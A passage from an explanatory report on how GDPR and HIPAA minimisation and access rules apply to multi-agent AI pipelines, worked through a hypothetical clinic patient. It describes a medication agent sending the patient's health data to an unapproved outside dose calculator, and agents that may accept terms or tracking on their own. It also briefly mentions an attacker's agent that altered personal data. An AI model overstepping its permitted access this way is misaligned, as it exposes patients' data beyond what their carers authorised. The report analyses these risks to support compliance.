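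The legal role of the company that owns the calculator depends on what it does with the data. If the company only works out the dose, it is a processor, but without the contract that the law requires. If it also keeps the data to improve its product, it is a controller for that use, and the clinic has disclosed health data without considering whether it was allowed to. The transfer may also be a personal data breach. If so, the clinic must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

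It is less clear whether the supplier becomes a controller for the call. The choice of who receives data is one of the essential means of processing, and a supplier that lets its agent contact any service on the internet has arguably taken that choice away from the clinic. But nobody at the supplier decided on this particular transfer. Courts do not appear to have ruled on the question.

The agent could have avoided most of these problems by sending only "65 or over, reduced kidney function". If the company had no account, cookie or history linking that request to Marsh, the calculator would have had no role under data protection law on the AEPD's analysis. Software that rewrites tool calls, such as ToolMinimize, can therefore change the clinic's legal position as well as its risk.

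When an agent chooses services for itself, the clinic may not know in advance who will receive patients' data, so it can't easily tell patients, who have a right to that information. The agent might also accept a service's terms or consent to tracking in exchange for access, creating a legal relationship that nobody wanted. The AEPD says agents should not give consent automatically without some control, and suggests one-time tokens that hide the user's identity from the service.

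### Purpose comes before need

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most here:

- **Purpose limitation.** The controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them.
- **Data minimisation.** The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.
- **Accountability.** The controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies.

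Article 25 turns these principles into design duties. A controller must build data protection into a system both when planning it and when running it. By default, the system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data the system collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores the data and who can access it.

Because the law measures need against a purpose, whoever writes the purpose has a lot of control over the result. The clinic could describe the same job in several ways:

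| Purpose | Does it justify access to Marsh's treatment for depression in 2015? |
| --- | --- |
| Choose an antibiotic and dose for this infection | No, if the agent has her current prescriptions |
| Manage her care | Arguably |
| Support clinical services | Nobody can tell |

The ICO sees a risk that organisations will set purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. It says they must have a clear purpose and communicate it, and that specifying a purpose for each stage of processing helps them judge and prove compliance. For a pipeline, this favours specifying a separate purpose for each agent's task rather than one for the whole job.

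The principle also requires data to be "adequate", so withholding too much can breach it, just as sharing too much can. For example, a filter that removes Marsh's allergies from her record leaves the medication agent with less data than safe prescribing requires.

Marsh's consent would not release the clinic from any of this. If she approves a request for data that the task doesn't need, the clinic still has to explain why it asked. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will often work as a basis for using health data in agents, since people need a genuine choice and the data flows are hard to explain. It also expects that agents may infer health data during tasks unrelated to health. An organisation needs either a legal basis for such inferences or technical measures to prevent them.

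### Sharing inside one organisation

Under the GDPR, agents in the same organisation generally may not share data they don't need. "Processing" includes retrieving data, using it and making it available, and internal transfers have no general exemption. Article 25 explicitly covers access.

Regulators have already enforced this in cases about people's access to data. In 2018, Portugal's data protection authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital centre €400,000, partly because its system had 985 accounts with doctor-level access when it employed only 296 doctors.

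For agents, the clearest support comes from the AEPD, which applies minimisation both to the processing as a whole and to each operation within it. In its example of a system that replies to emails automatically, the step that checks a reply's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the email needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text.

The claim's weak point is that Article 5 ties necessity to the purpose and doesn't mention the recipient's role. Marsh's treatment requires data on her kidney disease, so the clinic could argue that it is necessary for the purpose wherever it goes in the pipeline. Article 25 and the AEPD's reading make this a poor argument, but the AEPD's guide isn't binding. A regulator might also treat two agents on one server, whose messages nobody reads, less seriously than hundreds of unnecessary doctors' accounts.

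Data protection law may cover messages between the clinic's agents even though patients never see them. According to draft guidelines reported in Rijo (2026), *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, the steps between the first input and the final output may process personal data even if neither contains any.

### The American rule and its exceptions

In the United States, the Privacy Rule, a federal regulation under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. Its "minimum necessary" standard requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient data they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose.

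The standard has six exceptions:

- disclosures to a healthcare provider, or requests by one, for treatment;
- uses or disclosures made to the patient;
- uses or disclosures that the patient has authorised in the form the rule requires;
- disclosures to the government department that enforces the rule;
- uses or disclosures that another law requires;
- uses or disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's own rules.

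The treatment exception is narrower than it sounds. In HIPAA, a "disclosure" releases data outside the organisation, while a "use" stays inside it, and the exception doesn't mention uses. If Marsh's clinic were American, the standard would apply as follows:

| Flow | Does "minimum necessary" apply? |
| --- | --- |
| The clinic sends her record to a kidney specialist at another hospital for treatment | No |
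| The diagnosis agent passes her record to the clinic's own treatment agent | Yes, because this is a use |
| The clinic sends her record to the company that runs the medication agent | Yes, unless the company is itself a healthcare provider |
| The clinic gives Marsh a copy | No |

So the clinic could send the whole record to a doctor at another hospital without applying the standard, but would have to apply it before sending the record to its own agent. The common claim about internal sharing therefore holds under HIPAA too, despite the treatment exception.

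For internal uses, the rule requires an organisation to identify which people or groups in its workforce need access, which categories of data each needs, and on what conditions. This is much like Shi and colleagues' matching of roles to fields, except that the organisation assigns the roles. The procedure refers to people and doesn't mention software, but the general limit on uses covers whatever the clinic does with patient data, including through agents.

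The standard is also looser than its name suggests. A hospital's policy can give everyone who treats patients access to the whole record if the hospital states this explicitly in the policy and justifies it. An American clinic might try to write the same policy for its treatment agents, although the justification would be weaker for an agent that only sets doses.

Under HIPAA, an organisation may also sometimes rely on a professional, on its staff or at a business associate, who states that they are requesting only the minimum necessary information, provided the reliance is reasonable in the circumstances. An agent isn't a professional in this sense, and an agent card would be a poor substitute for a professional's statement.

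### Access policies, catalogues and whitelists

The AEPD's advice starts with an access policy. For each processing activity, the controller should define which services and data stores the agents may access, following the "need to know" principle, and make sure the limits work.

This depends on a data catalogue, an inventory that labels data with details such as its source, owner, age and quality. The labels can apply to whole files or single fields. If the catalogue labelled the two entries in Marsh's medical history separately, the clinic could share the one on kidney disease and withhold the one on depression. Emails and meeting minutes are harder to label because they have no fixed format. For these, the AEPD suggests automatic labelling, then using software to extract only the details a task needs.

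The controller should also keep a catalogue of approved services, with their versions, their reliability and the situations they suit. Using it as a whitelist would have stopped the medication agent from contacting the dose calculator. It would also stop calls to services that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. The AEPD wants the catalogue to cover internal services too, and each activity can have its own shorter list. For instance, an agent that looks up regulations doesn't need web access if it has a current copy of them.

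An agent can sometimes avoid needing data by asking a different question. To find out whether an employee is invited to an event, it could download the guest list, which exposes everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD points out that this choice has little to do with AI, because a human assistant could also make the mistake of downloading the list.

The guide also cites a security rule of thumb called the "rule of 2". Without supervision, an agent should do at most two of three things: handle untrusted input, access sensitive data and act automatically. A clinic agent that read emails from the public, opened patient records and sent replies without review would break the rule. The AEPD presents this as a minimum, and following it doesn't prove that the agent needs the records it can open. The AEPD's separate advice on memory applies the same principles to the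 data agents keep.

The ICO's report is less technical, but it points out that splitting a job between several specialised agents can improve accuracy while making it harder to see which data the system uses and where it makes decisions. Narrow roles help with data minimisation only if the clinic can still follow the data between agents.

### Later statements and enforcement

The EDPB has not published guidelines devoted to agents. Its closest recent text, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers the collection of training data. It confirms that regulators should decide case by case who is a controller, joint controller or processor, and it recommends precise collection criteria and filters to minimise data.

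The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (May 2026) explain how its data protection treaty, Convention 108+, applies to systems built on language models. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The guidelines warn that a risk assessment doesn't make processing lawful by itself, and may show that the processing should never start. According to Rijo, the August version adds that calling a system an agent doesn't change who is controller or processor. It also recommends separating permission to read data from permission to change, send or delete it. The responsible committee planned to adopt the guidelines in November.

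Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies in the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) reports that it raised "critical data protection concerns" with several of them. An agent connected to someone's email can also read messages from people who don't know it exists. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents accessed, but have now promised not to. The Commission announced no fine, but said it would take further action if necessary.

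No regulator appears to have penalised an organisation for sharing too much data between agents. Spain's first notified data breach involving an agent was an outside attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*. The attacker's agent logged in to an organisation's system, found a flaw, and could then alter personal data and read invoices. The Irish regulator expects to see more cases involving agents, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*.

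These texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Legal force |
| --- | --- |
| GDPR; UK GDPR; HIPAA Privacy Rule | Binding law |
| EDPB guidelines on controllers and processors | Not binding, but they represent the regulators' shared reading of the GDPR |
| EDPB guidelines on web scraping | Consultation version, not binding |
| AEPD guide | Guidance from a regulator that enforces the GDPR in Spain |
| ICO report | A discussion of risks; the ICO plans to set out its expectations in a code of practice |
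| Council of Europe guidelines | Draft interpretation of a treaty, with no new duties |
| Data Protection Commission statement | Account of one regulator's position and the promises it obtained |

The AEPD's guide can be useful outside Spain because its analysis rests on the GDPR, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*.

The GDPR may change. In 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital rules. The campaign group noyb reports in *AI* (2026) that member states have approved an amendment that it believes creates large loopholes for AI. Member states' approval alone does not bring an amendment into force.

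### What the law leaves to designers

The GDPR and HIPAA both limit data to what is necessary, but neither supplies a test for what an agent in a given role needs. The AEPD tells controllers to define access but doesn't explain how to choose the data fields. The ICO accepts that it is still unclear which technical measures will let agents reach their goals while processing data appropriately. HIPAA requires a list of roles and data categories, but leaves the organisation to decide which category belongs to which role.

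Removal tests could fill part of this gap. If a clinic has tested its medication agent on pairs of invented patients and kept the results, it can justify its choice of fields better than a clinic that copied the list from the supplier's description. This is useful under the accountability principle, although the regulators' texts don't endorse such tests.

Passing the test is also different from complying with the law. A court might well accept that a confirming test result is necessary for safe treatment, even though Zhang and colleagues' version of the test would exclude it.

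Article 25 lets a controller take cost and the state of the art into account when choosing protective measures, so a small clinic wouldn't have to test all 256 subsets of an eight-field record. But Article 5 has no exception for cost, so the clinic can't justify sending Marsh's home address to the medication agent by saying it would have been expensive to find out whether the agent needed it.
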